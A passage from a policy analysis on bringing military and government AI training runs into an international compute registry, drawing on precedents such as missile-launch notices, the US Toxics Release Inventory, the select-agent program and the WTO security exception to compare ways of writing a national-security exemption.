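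The agreement protects secrets by letting each side leave some facts vague or unstated. For a launch from a submarine, a government can name only a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which doesn't help anyone find the submarine. It can also choose the size of the impact area it announces, and it doesn't have to give the purpose of the test or describe the warhead. The agreement doesn't cover missiles with shorter ranges.

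A similar notice for the armed force in case D might state that a government run above 10^26 FLOP will begin in the first half of March and last about three months. It would be a summary declaration with no data, code or agency name, sent before the run, when a registry needs it. A later update could give the final number of operations, which inspectors could compare with chip use.

The Hague Code of Conduct, which began in 2002, extends the idea to more than 140 countries. Members promise to announce ballistic missile and space launches, and to publish a yearly outline of their missile policies with the number and general type of missiles they launched. Austria runs the system for exchanging the notices. Like the biodefence form, the code isn't legally binding, and participation has been uneven. China, Iran and North Korea have not joined. Russia stopped sending notices for a time, starting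 in 2008, and in 2010 the United States promised to announce most, but not all, of its long-range missile launches.

Small groups of rivals have sometimes done better. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. Russia suspended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in February 2023, but said it would keep sending notices under the 1988 agreement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that in bilateral treaties the parties' own inspectors do the checking in 95% of cases. They describe how 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both countries accepted foreign inspectors next to some of their most sensitive military factories because each got the same access in return.

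States also have more reason to give notice of missile launches than of training runs. Infrared satellites detect a large launch within minutes, so a government that sends no notice gains little secrecy and risks having the launch mistaken for an attack. A training run produces no such signal and is unlikely to be mistaken for an attack, so a state can leave one out of its declarations and expect that its rivals won't know for months, if ever. Continuous records of chip use would reduce this difference, which is a reason to set them up before relying on advance notices.

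Even an honest notice can fail if the government that receives it doesn't pass it to the right people. Norway told Russia weeks in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message didn't reach the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile from a submarine, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before they saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. A registry would need to send its entries to the analysts who watch foreign data centres as well as to the diplomats who negotiated the registry.

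## How civil registers left out the military, and how some brought it in

A registry of training runs written for companies would have more in common with pollution registers, aviation rules and chemical laws, written mostly for businesses, than with weapons treaties, which governments wrote to control armies. Many of these civil rules left out the armed forces, and a few added them later. The closest precedent for adding government to a registry designed for firms is an American register of toxic chemicals.

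### From factories to army bases

The US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every year, factories tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much of each listed chemical they released or sent away as waste, and the EPA publishes the figures. Under the EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026), a private facility normally has to report if it has the equivalent of ten full-time employees, belongs to a listed industry and handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical. The EPA can fine facilities that are required to report and don't.

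The 1986 law put this duty on the owners and operators of facilities, but its definition of "person" left out federal agencies. An air force base could use the same paint-stripping solvent as a private aircraft factory and report nothing. Companies that ran government-owned sites under contract did have to report, starting in the first year, 1987, if they used enough of the chemicals. The same rule for training runs would cover the private contractor in case C but not the armed force in case D.

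President Clinton closed most of this gap in August 1993 with Executive Order 12856. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Compliance With Right-to-Know Laws and Pollution Prevention Requirements* (1993), adds federal agencies to the definition of "person" and makes the head of each agency responsible for its compliance. It also drops the industry list for federal sites, so military bases and prisons have to report only if they are federal, as EPA's *Federal Facilities by Industry* explains. Clinton could do this without a new law because a president can give orders to federal agencies.

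The order also directed agencies to require contractors, in future contracts, to supply the information the agencies need for their reports. At a contractor-run site, both the contractor and the agency report. The EPA puts only the agency's report in its database, to avoid counting the same chemicals twice, according to its *Toxics Release Inventory Data for Federal Facilities* (2022). A training-run registry could treat the contractor in case C the same way and keep one entry for the run.

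### What the agencies reported

The first reports under the order covered 1994. For 1996, 133 federal facilities, which the original law had left out, reported releasing 6.5 million pounds of listed chemicals. The Defense Department had 74 of those facilities and released 4.0 million pounds, or 62% of the total.

The Department of Defense's *Public Data Report On Toxics Release Inventory Data for 1994-1997* puts the department's on-site releases in 1997 at 3.9 million pounds, only about 0.19% of the 2.1 billion pounds that private industry released in 1996. A register covering only companies had therefore missed very little by weight, though that was little comfort to people living beside an air base.

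The department also reported that it had cut its releases by 56% since 1994, ahead of the order's goal of halving them by 1999. Base closures after the Cold War probably caused some of that drop, so not all of it can be attributed to the register.

By 2023, the number of federal facilities reporting had risen to 449, almost two-thirds of them in the national security sector. Much of the increase probably comes from a 2001 rule that lowered the reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds a year. EPA's *Waste Management by Federal Facilities* notes that most of the waste the military reports comes from ammunition used on firing ranges. The threshold can therefore matter as much as who has to report. A training-run registry that extended its coverage to militaries but kept its threshold at 10^26 FLOP might receive no military entries for years.

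Even a pollution form can reveal military plans, because facilities use it to forecast their waste for the next two years. In its 1996 report, the Army's ammunition plant in Radford, Virginia, forecast that it would recycle and treat ten times as much nitric acid by 1998. It expected to install a new system for making dinitrotoluene, an ingredient of explosives and propellants, but later dropped the plan. The Army evidently tolerated this disclosure. A forecast of a military data centre's chip use would be more sensitive, because rivals could use it to learn when a large model was coming.

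The Radford plant also overstated its 1995 recycling, reporting 34 million pounds instead of 3.4 million. This did not match the plant's earlier report. Comparing a training run's estimated size with its final figure could reveal similar mistakes.

### Enforcement, exemptions and the duty today

A company that fails to report can face fines and lawsuits from private citizens, but the order doesn't subject federal agencies to either. The EPA may inspect their sites, though the order only encourages them to cooperate. An agency must promptly correct any violation the EPA finds, and the EPA reports on compliance to the president every year. To the extent this works, it works because the EPA and the agencies it inspects all answer to the president, whereas countries in an international registry have no common superior.

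The order also has a national-security exemption, but only the president can grant it, for a particular facility and at the request of the agency's head. The procedure comes from the law on cleaning up polluted sites, which limits each exemption to one year, though the president can renew it. The president must also tell Congress within 30 days and give reasons, so legislators know that a facility is missing even if the public doesn't.

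The order does not cover military bases in other countries, because it applies only within US customs territory. A training-run registry with the same limit would miss a model that an army trained in a data centre abroad.

The current legal basis for the duty to report is unclear. EPA's *TRI Laws and Regulatory Activities* lists later executive orders and says that none of them changed the duty. But a 2018 order revoked the 2015 order that, according to EPA's *Federal Facilities Complying with EPCRA 302, 304, 311, 312*, had been the most recent to require full compliance. According to EPA's *CEQ Memo on Federal Facility Reporting to the TRI Program*, a White House memo made the duty somewhat clearer in April 2021. President Biden then repeated the duty in Executive Order 14096 (Federal Register, 2023), but President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025.

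Agencies appear to have kept reporting after the 2015 and 2023 orders were revoked. The Department of Defense's *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act/Toxics Release Inventory* still cites those orders as grounds for continuing to report. EPA's *Federal Facilities* (2025), last updated in March 2026, states that all federal facilities are subject to the reporting requirements. The practice has outlasted several changes of president, but a president could probably end it without Congress's approval.

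### One definition for army and university laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program avoided this problem by including government from the start. It registers American laboratories that hold especially dangerous germs and toxins, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. In 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, Congress extended the program to everyone who possesses these germs and toxins. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory, which a military exemption would have left off the register.

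The programme's rules apply to any "entity", defined to include federal, state and local agencies, universities and companies. They have no general exemption for defence. A little over 200 organisations have been on the register in recent years. The largest groups are universities and state and local government laboratories, while federal laboratories make up very roughly one in seven.

Two civilian bodies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and part of the Agriculture Department, run the programme and can stop a military laboratory's work. In July 2019 the CDC suspended the registration of the Army's main infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, partly because of problems with how it decontaminated waste water. The laboratory regained its full registration in 2020. For a public body, suspension is a much better penalty than a fine. A training-run registry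 has no obvious equivalent unless chip suppliers or data centres refuse to serve developers that haven't registered.

Registration doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a mistake. For about a decade, the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent out anthrax samples that its staff wrongly believed they had killed. The laboratory was registered and open to inspection throughout, but nobody discovered the error until 2015, when a private company in Maryland grew live bacteria from a sample.

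Most of the register is confidential. The 2002 law protects details of individual laboratories from freedom-of-information requests, and the public gets mainly yearly totals. When the CDC suspended the Fort Detrick laboratory, it declined to give its full reasons, citing national security. That secrecy probably makes military registration easier to accept. But the CDC, unlike a foreign inspector, is also part of the same government as the Army.

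### Climate reports that hide military fuel

State-based reporting can still miss the military, as it has with greenhouse-gas emissions. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, governments report emissions from their whole territory, whoever causes them. Emissions from an army's trucks and heated barracks should therefore count, and no rule exempts the armed forces as a whole.

Part of the gap dates from the 1997 Kyoto conference, where the US Defense Department had pressed to protect its operations. Under a decision made there, national totals exclude emissions from fuel sold to ships and aircraft for international transport, which governments list separately, and emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter. Governments are supposed to count emissions from other operations in the total of at least one country involved, but it isn't always clear which one.

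The present rules for reporting emissions under the 2015 Paris Agreement require almost all countries to report regularly, but let a government merge categories to protect confidential military information. A country could, for example, add its air force's fuel to a broad civilian category and still report an accurate national total. This does little harm to a climate inventory, because warming depends on total emissions. Merging would do much more harm in a registry of training runs, because other states want to know about individual runs, and a merged total could hide one very large military run among several commercial ones.

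Nobody knows how much of the world's military emissions goes unreported. Two British organisations, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, estimated in 2022 that the world's armed forces cause about 5.5% of global emissions, with a range of 3.3% to 7%. They had usable data from only a few countries, mostly in NATO, and extrapolated to the rest largely from the number of military personnel. Their figure covers the whole military footprint, including the factories that supply armies, which many governments already count under industry. The unreported share must therefore be smaller.

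Another weakness of reporting by states is that when a government stops filing, its companies disappear from the international record along with its army. The United States, for example, did not submit the inventory it owed in April 2025, and in January 2026 President Trump announced that the country would leave the convention. If firms reported directly, they could keep filing unless their government forbade it.

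### Satellites with vague job descriptions

The UN register of space objects includes military satellites, but often records little of use about them. Under a convention in force since 1976, which has no military exemption, the state that launches a satellite sends the UN the satellite's designation, date and place of launch, basic orbit and "general function".

Governments have met the last requirement with stock phrases. The United States has described spy satellites as practical uses of space technology such as weather or communications. The Soviet Union often wrote that its military satellites were investigating the upper atmosphere and outer space. Russia has since been a little more candid, and commonly records that a satellite is for its defence ministry's use.

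These entries are still useful because other countries can check the date and orbit against their own radar and telescope observations, even though the stated function is vague. A training-run entry could similarly give the run's exact size, dates and location but describe its purpose only as "government use".

States have registered most, but not all, of the objects they have launched. In 2017 the US Air Force launched its unmanned X-37B spaceplane, which released several small satellites in orbit. After the spaceplane landed in 2019, Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who keeps his own catalogue of satellites, complained that the United States had not registered the satellites it released. Outsiders can find such omissions because satellites, unlike training runs, are visible from the ground.

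Registration also tends to come after launch, because the convention requires it only "as soon as practicable". That would be too late for a training-run registry.

### Aircraft and warships

Aviation law excludes the military more openly. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization, applies only to civil aircraft. Article 3 excludes state aircraft, defined as those "used in military, customs and police services". An aircraft's status depends on its use, so a state-owned airline's jet is civil while it carries tourists. If an air force charters the same jet to move troops, it may become a state aircraft for that flight, although lawyers disagree about some of these cases.

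A use test works tolerably for aircraft because each flight usually has one purpose, which isn't true of a general-purpose AI model.

Article 3 does require state aircraft, including military ones, to get permission before entering another country's airspace. It also requires governments to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their own state aircraft. Each government decides how to do that, and the convention doesn't require it to file those rules with anyone.

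The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires slightly more of navies. Article 236 exempts warships and other vessels on government non-commercial service from the convention's environmental rules. But each state must ensure that these ships act consistently with the rules "so far as is reasonable and practicable", through measures that don't impair their operations. The navy's own government judges what is practicable, so a clause like this has little effect unless someone in that country turns it into a firm rule.

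The main treaty on pollution from ships exempts warships, but in 1987 the US Congress required the Navy to stop dumping plastic at sea. The Navy said it couldn't meet the original deadline of the end of 1993, and Congress gave its surface ships five more years. By then the Navy had developed machines that melt plastic waste into discs for storage on board.

International safety rules make large commercial ships broadcast their identity and position through tracking beacons, but only encourage warships to do the same. American warships often kept their beacons off for secrecy. In 2017 two US destroyers collided with merchant ships in separate accidents, killing 17 sailors, and the Navy then told its ships to broadcast in busy waters. The missing signals weren't the main cause of either collision, but the change shows that a navy may find some disclosure workable once secrecy visibly endangers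 its own crews. Leaving a training run out of a registry would seldom put a government's own people in such visible danger.

### Chemicals and dangerous sites in Europe

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, created a large cross-border registry to which firms report. Companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year generally register it with the European Chemicals Agency. A company that works for an army isn't automatically exempt, but Article 2(3) lets a member state allow exemptions "in specific cases for certain substances" when its defence requires them.

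This leaves the decision to the government, so a supplier of missile coatings can't declare itself exempt the way a developer can under the AI Act's military exclusion. The member states have also agreed a voluntary code of conduct on how they grant these exemptions. In June 2025, as part of a package to speed up rearmament, the European Commission proposed to stop limiting the exemptions to specific cases and certain substances. That could replace individual decisions with a general exemption.

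The Seveso directive, by contrast, excludes "military establishments, installations or storage facilities". It requires operators of civilian sites that store large amounts of dangerous substances to notify national authorities of what they hold and how they would prevent a major accident. An army depot therefore doesn't have to report explosives that a private factory would.

In July 2011, 98 containers of munitions exploded at a naval base in Cyprus, killing 13 people and wrecking the island's largest power station, which was next door. Cypriot officials had seized the munitions from a ship two years earlier and left them in the open. The version of the directive then in force had the same military exclusion, so it gave no civilian safety inspector a duty to examine the danger to the civilian power station. Notification might not have prevented the explosion, since officials already knew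 about the containers and had received warnings.

Some governments have their own rules for military sites that civil registers leave out. Britain's defence ministry has applied major-accident rules modelled on the civilian ones to its sites, which its own safety staff supervise. A similar arrangement could be a first step for a training-run registry, because defence ministries would at least have to collect the information. Foreign governments would still see none of it until someone agreed to send them a summary.

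### Adding the military to a training-run registry

The climate and space registers show that making states responsible for filing doesn't by itself produce useful military entries. The rules must also explicitly include military activity and require a separate entry for each run, with its size and date. Otherwise a government can comply by sending a combined total or a stock phrase.

A firm-based registry could extend its coverage as the Toxics Release Inventory did. Each member government would order its ministries and armed forces to complete the same entry as a company, signed by the head of the agency. Governments could do this years after the registry opened, without renegotiating the duty on firms. The United States took seven reporting years, from 1987 to 1994, to make this change for chemicals. At the pace of growth described earlier, several generations of AI models would appear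 in seven years, so the registry agreement should probably set a date for the orders.

However, Clinton's order was easier to accept in one respect, because toxic waste is a by-product of running a base, and an air force loses little when outsiders learn how much solvent it uses. A large training run, by contrast, may be the military project itself. The select-agent register is a more encouraging comparison because it covers some of the Army's most sensitive biological work, but only officials of the same government receive its entries.

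An order is also easy to withdraw, and other countries would have no say. They could ask each government to put the duty into legislation, or to promise in the agreement that it will notify the registry before changing the order. The simplest protection is to copy the select-agent rules and name government agencies in the first definition of who must report. That would make the negotiations harder, since defence ministries would object at the outset. Extending the definition later avoids that early dispute, but it relies on future governments choosing to include their own armed forces.

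## Whether a national-security exemption can be kept narrow

If the major military powers will join a registry only when it exempts some of their defence work, the drafters have to decide how much the exemption may hide and who may use it. Those decisions depend first on what a government would lose by declaring a military training run.

### What existence and size would reveal

Armed forces may want to hide a run's existence and size as well as its data, code and purpose.

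Suppose a government declares only that a state body used 3×10^26 FLOP between March and May. A rival learns that the government could spare about 100,000 H100s for three months, and that its forces may have a new model by summer. The rival can also estimate the model's size. If the developer used 20 to 100 tokens of training data per parameter, a common range, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives 0.7 to 1.6 trillion parameters. This estimate would be too low for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent ones do. From the model's size, the rival could roughly estimate how many copies the army's chips could run at once.

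The dates of training runs are most sensitive in wartime, when a large run might suggest that an army is preparing something new. A state about to overtake its rivals also has reason to keep its runs secret, because those rivals might try to steal or sabotage the model.

Still, a rival may already know about a data centre of this size, and a government could report a run's dates only to the nearest quarter. The case for hiding a run's existence is therefore weaker at this scale than the very strong case for hiding its content, except in wartime or for projects that a government never acknowledges.

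### Five ways to write the exemption

In a state-based agreement with a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the simplest exemption is a blanket exclusion of armed forces, defence ministries and intelligence agencies. Each government decides which projects these bodies run, and the registry receives no information about them. A government that moves a civil laboratory into its defence ministry can hide all the laboratory's later runs, including those for hospitals or tax offices. Adding a duty to report "so far as practicable", like the law of the sea's clause on warships, would change little.

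Under an exclusive-purpose test, like the one in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, the developer or ministry decides whether a model will serve only defence or security, and a court can review that decision only if it learns of the run. The registry receives entries for models with mixed uses but nothing about purely military ones. A state that relabels a civil run as military has to give up the model's civil uses, or pretend to. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the hypothetical run costs about $400 million, so few companies would agree to give up those uses unless the government paid. But a ministry could exempt a model in good faith and release a civil version two years later.

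A self-judging clause lets the state alone decide which entries to withhold, and the registry may not learn that the state has used the clause. A government can easily relabel a civil run as a national-security run, since it doesn't have to move staff or give up sales.

Under a notified exemption, the state decides which runs are exempt but must send the registry each exempt run's size and dates. The registry doesn't learn the developer, purpose, data or test results. A state that relabels a civil run as national-security work can hide those details, but it must still report its chip-hours. Other governments can also count the notices, and they would have good reason to question a country that exempted nine of its ten large runs.

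The last design is a time-limited exemption, which ends when the model or anything derived from it enters civil use. The state must then file a full entry, much as nuclear safeguards resume under paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 when material returns to peaceful use. Labelling a civil run as national-security work would therefore only delay its entry, and the delay is short if a company wants to sell the model within months. However, the developer may be the only one who knows where a civil model came from. A government could use its secret model to generate training data for a new civil one and deny any connection, so "derived" would have to include models trained largely on another model's output. The registry also can't tell that an entry is overdue if it was never told about the run, so this exemption requires the state to give notice at the start.

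### How a trade tribunal reviewed a security clause

Governments that want a self-judging clause often point to trade law. Article XXI(b) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or take place during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

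In 2014 and 2016 Russia restricted road and rail freight from Ukraine to Central Asia. It banned some goods and made other shipments go through Belarus. Ukraine complained to the WTO in September 2016. Russia invoked the security exception in WTO rules and argued that it alone could judge its security needs, so the panel hearing the case had no power to review them. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel couldn't review Russia's use of the exception.

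The WTO panel in *Russia* (2019) rejected this argument and treated each part of the clause differently. It decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It let Russia define its own security interests, but only in good faith, and said that relabelling ordinary trade interests as security interests would be a glaring example of abuse. Russia could also decide which measures were necessary, as long as they had a plausible connection to the emergency. The less an emergency resembles armed conflict, the more precisely a state has to explain which interests are at stake.

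The panel did this without seeing any secrets. Russia wouldn't describe the emergency directly, but it offered a "hypothetical" about unrest in a neighbouring country and pointed to a passage in Ukraine's trade policy report. The panel relied on UN General Assembly resolutions and other countries' sanctions on Russia to find that an emergency had existed since 2014. Russia won the case, which *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes as an unusual outcome for a WTO dispute.

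The panel also looked at how governments negotiated the clause in 1947. A War Department representative on the American delegation wanted each country to interpret the exception for itself, but the delegation rejected the idea. An American delegate then told the other countries that too wide an exception would permit "anything under the sun".

Later panels took a similar approach, but the states that relied on the clause did less well. The Saudi Gazette reported that a panel in 2020 accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the panel still found a breach because Saudi Arabia had not applied criminal penalties to beoutQ, a pirate broadcaster. The panel saw no plausible link between withholding those penalties and protecting the country.

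In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, which the United States had defended by arguing that a worldwide surplus of steel was an emergency. Johnson, in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, explains that the panel gave governments broad discretion over what is necessary but required that one of the circumstances listed in the exemption actually exist. Third World Network reports that later that month another panel rejected an American rule on marking goods with their country of origin for the same reason.

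The United States kept its tariffs. A trade official said the WTO had no authority to "second-guess" a country's response to security threats, according to AIST's *WTO Rejects Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariffs*. The government also appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because of a deadlock over appointments. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that the appeal put the cases on hold indefinitely.

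In March 2026 the United States asked WTO members to reinterpret the clause so that each country would decide for itself even whether an emergency exists. A panel would only "note the invocation", as quoted in IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). The United States claims support from many other members, but Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* describes it as largely alone in its hard line. The WTO's ministerial meeting that month achieved relatively little, according to Policy Interns (2026).

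The 2019 ruling shows that a clause containing the words "which it considers necessary" can still be reviewed if the drafters also list circumstances that outsiders can check. A registry could let a state withhold an entry only during an armed conflict or for a model trained on classified data. A tribunal could confirm the conflict from public sources, but it would need managed access to confirm anything about the data.

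Drafters should be more careful with Article XXI(a), which lets a country withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. The provision doesn't list the circumstances in which a country may do this. A registry consists entirely of information that states provide, so copying the provision into the agreement could make every entry optional.

Review would also be harder for a registry than for trade. Ukrainian exporters knew that Russia had stopped their lorries, but people outside a government may not know that it has left out a training run. The Russian case also took about two and a half years from complaint to ruling. At that pace, the invented run, which takes three months, would be over long before a ruling. A notice requirement helps with the first problem, since other states at least know what to challenge.

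An American proposal from December 2024, which IELP Blog compares with the 2026 text, offers a different remedy. A country harmed by a security measure could seek "rebalancing" without anyone having to decide whether the measure was justified. In a registry, other states might withhold entries for as much computing as a state had exempted. This would discourage exemptions without exposing secrets, but it would leave everyone with less information. The agreement would also need to set the terms in advance. China answered the American steel tariffs with its own, and in 2023 a panel found that those broke WTO rules too, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*.

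### One model trained in two stages

Suppose a firm pre-trains a general model with 3×10^26 FLOP and sells it to the public. A defence ministry takes a copy and trains it further on classified data with 5×10^24 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s about two weeks. The ministry also uses its own staff and chips to train a separate model, solely for defence, with 3×10^26 FLOP. The table shows what the state has to report under each exemption.

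| Exemption | Firm's general model | Ministry's version, if only new FLOP count | Ministry's version, if the total counts | Separate defence-only run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket exclusion | Full entry | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Exclusive-purpose test | Full entry | Nothing | Disputed | Nothing |
| Self-judging clause | Full entry, unless the state withholds it | Nothing | Full entry, unless the state withholds it | Full entry, unless the state withholds it |
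| Notified exemption | Full entry | Nothing | Size and dates | Size and dates |
| Time-limited exemption, without a notice | Full entry | Nothing, even after civil use | Nothing until civil use, then a full entry | Nothing until civil use, then a full entry |

If the registry counts only new FLOP, the ministry's version is at 5% of the threshold and doesn't need an entry, so the choice of exemption doesn't affect it. If the registry counts total FLOP, the version is a run of 3.05×10^26 FLOP and the choice of exemption matters a great deal. The counting rule doesn't affect the defence-only run, because all its FLOP are new.

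The case is disputed because an exclusive-purpose test could apply either to the finished model or to the computing used to train it. The ministry's finished version serves only defence, which suggests that it is exempt, but over 98% of the total computing also produced a commercial model, which suggests the opposite. The agreement would have to specify which one the test covers.

If only new FLOP counted, the firm and the ministry could also each do 9×10^25 FLOP of one large run and report neither part.

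A small amount of further training can also make an important difference to how a model behaves. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the American military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Developers can make a model refuse less often with far less than 5×10^24 FLOP, so the firm's entry might list safety tests that no longer describe how the military version behaves.

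Counting the total also creates problems. If the ministry updated its model every month, it would have to file twelve notices a year for about 6×10^25 FLOP of new training, and their timing could reveal when its forces were preparing for something. The agreement could ignore updates below, say, 10^24 FLOP.

A notice that gave only the total would also help a government cheat. The ministry could declare 3.05×10^26 FLOP when its own chips had done only 5×10^24, and use the difference to account for about 208 million chip-hours spent on a secret run. Each notice should therefore list new and inherited FLOP separately and refer to the original model's entry. The reference would reveal which company's model the ministry uses, so a government might want to show it only to inspectors.

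### Separating civil and military work

An exemption would be easier to police if military AI had its own models, data, staff and buildings. Inspectors could then treat any general-purpose model at an exempt site as a violation. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) recommends that universities and companies commit to separating civilian and military personnel, models, infrastructure and funding. It also calls for institutions to disclose military funding and to protect students from being drawn into classified work without their clear consent.

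They mainly want to protect open research, and they would let each institution write its own rules. They also warn that computing centres and models could become lawful military targets if armed forces use them, which gives companies another reason to keep military and civilian work separate.

Data are the easiest to separate because secrecy law already restricts where classified material can go. Under the Pentagon plan described by The Decoder, training would embed surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the model. The model might then repeat secrets to its users, so the ministry would have its own reasons to keep it out of civil use. In that case, the time-limited exemption might last for as long as the model is in use.

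Staff are harder to separate. Few people can train models at this scale, and a ministry that hires a leading company will probably want the same engineers who built the commercial version. An agreement could require them to do only government or only commercial work for a fixed period, but they would still take what they had learned with them when they switched.

The hardest part is separating military models from civilian ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the gap between civilian and military applications is unusually small in modern AI. The Pentagon agreed in May 2026 to put technology from seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, on its classified networks, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). An army that had to train its own general model would need another run of 3×10^26 FLOP, costing perhaps $400 million,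 and the model might still lag behind commercial ones.

Even separate access can slow work down. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the military platform's restrictions, such as not being able to build AI agents there, rather than the quality of its models.

A more practical approach is to separate the stages of training and exempt only later training on classified data, similar to Euratom's rule for defence material. This doesn't work when a nationalised project trains one general model for both hospitals and intelligence agencies from the start. A test that exempts only models built exclusively for national security would still require that model to be registered, whereas a blanket exclusion would keep it out of the registry if the defence ministry ran the project.

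Strict separation of military and commercial models could leave the registry with less information. When an army shares a commercial model, the model's training run already has a full entry. If separation rules made the army train its own model, an exclusive-purpose test would exempt the new run because it would serve only defence. A registry that encourages separation should therefore require a notice of size and dates for every exempt run above the threshold.
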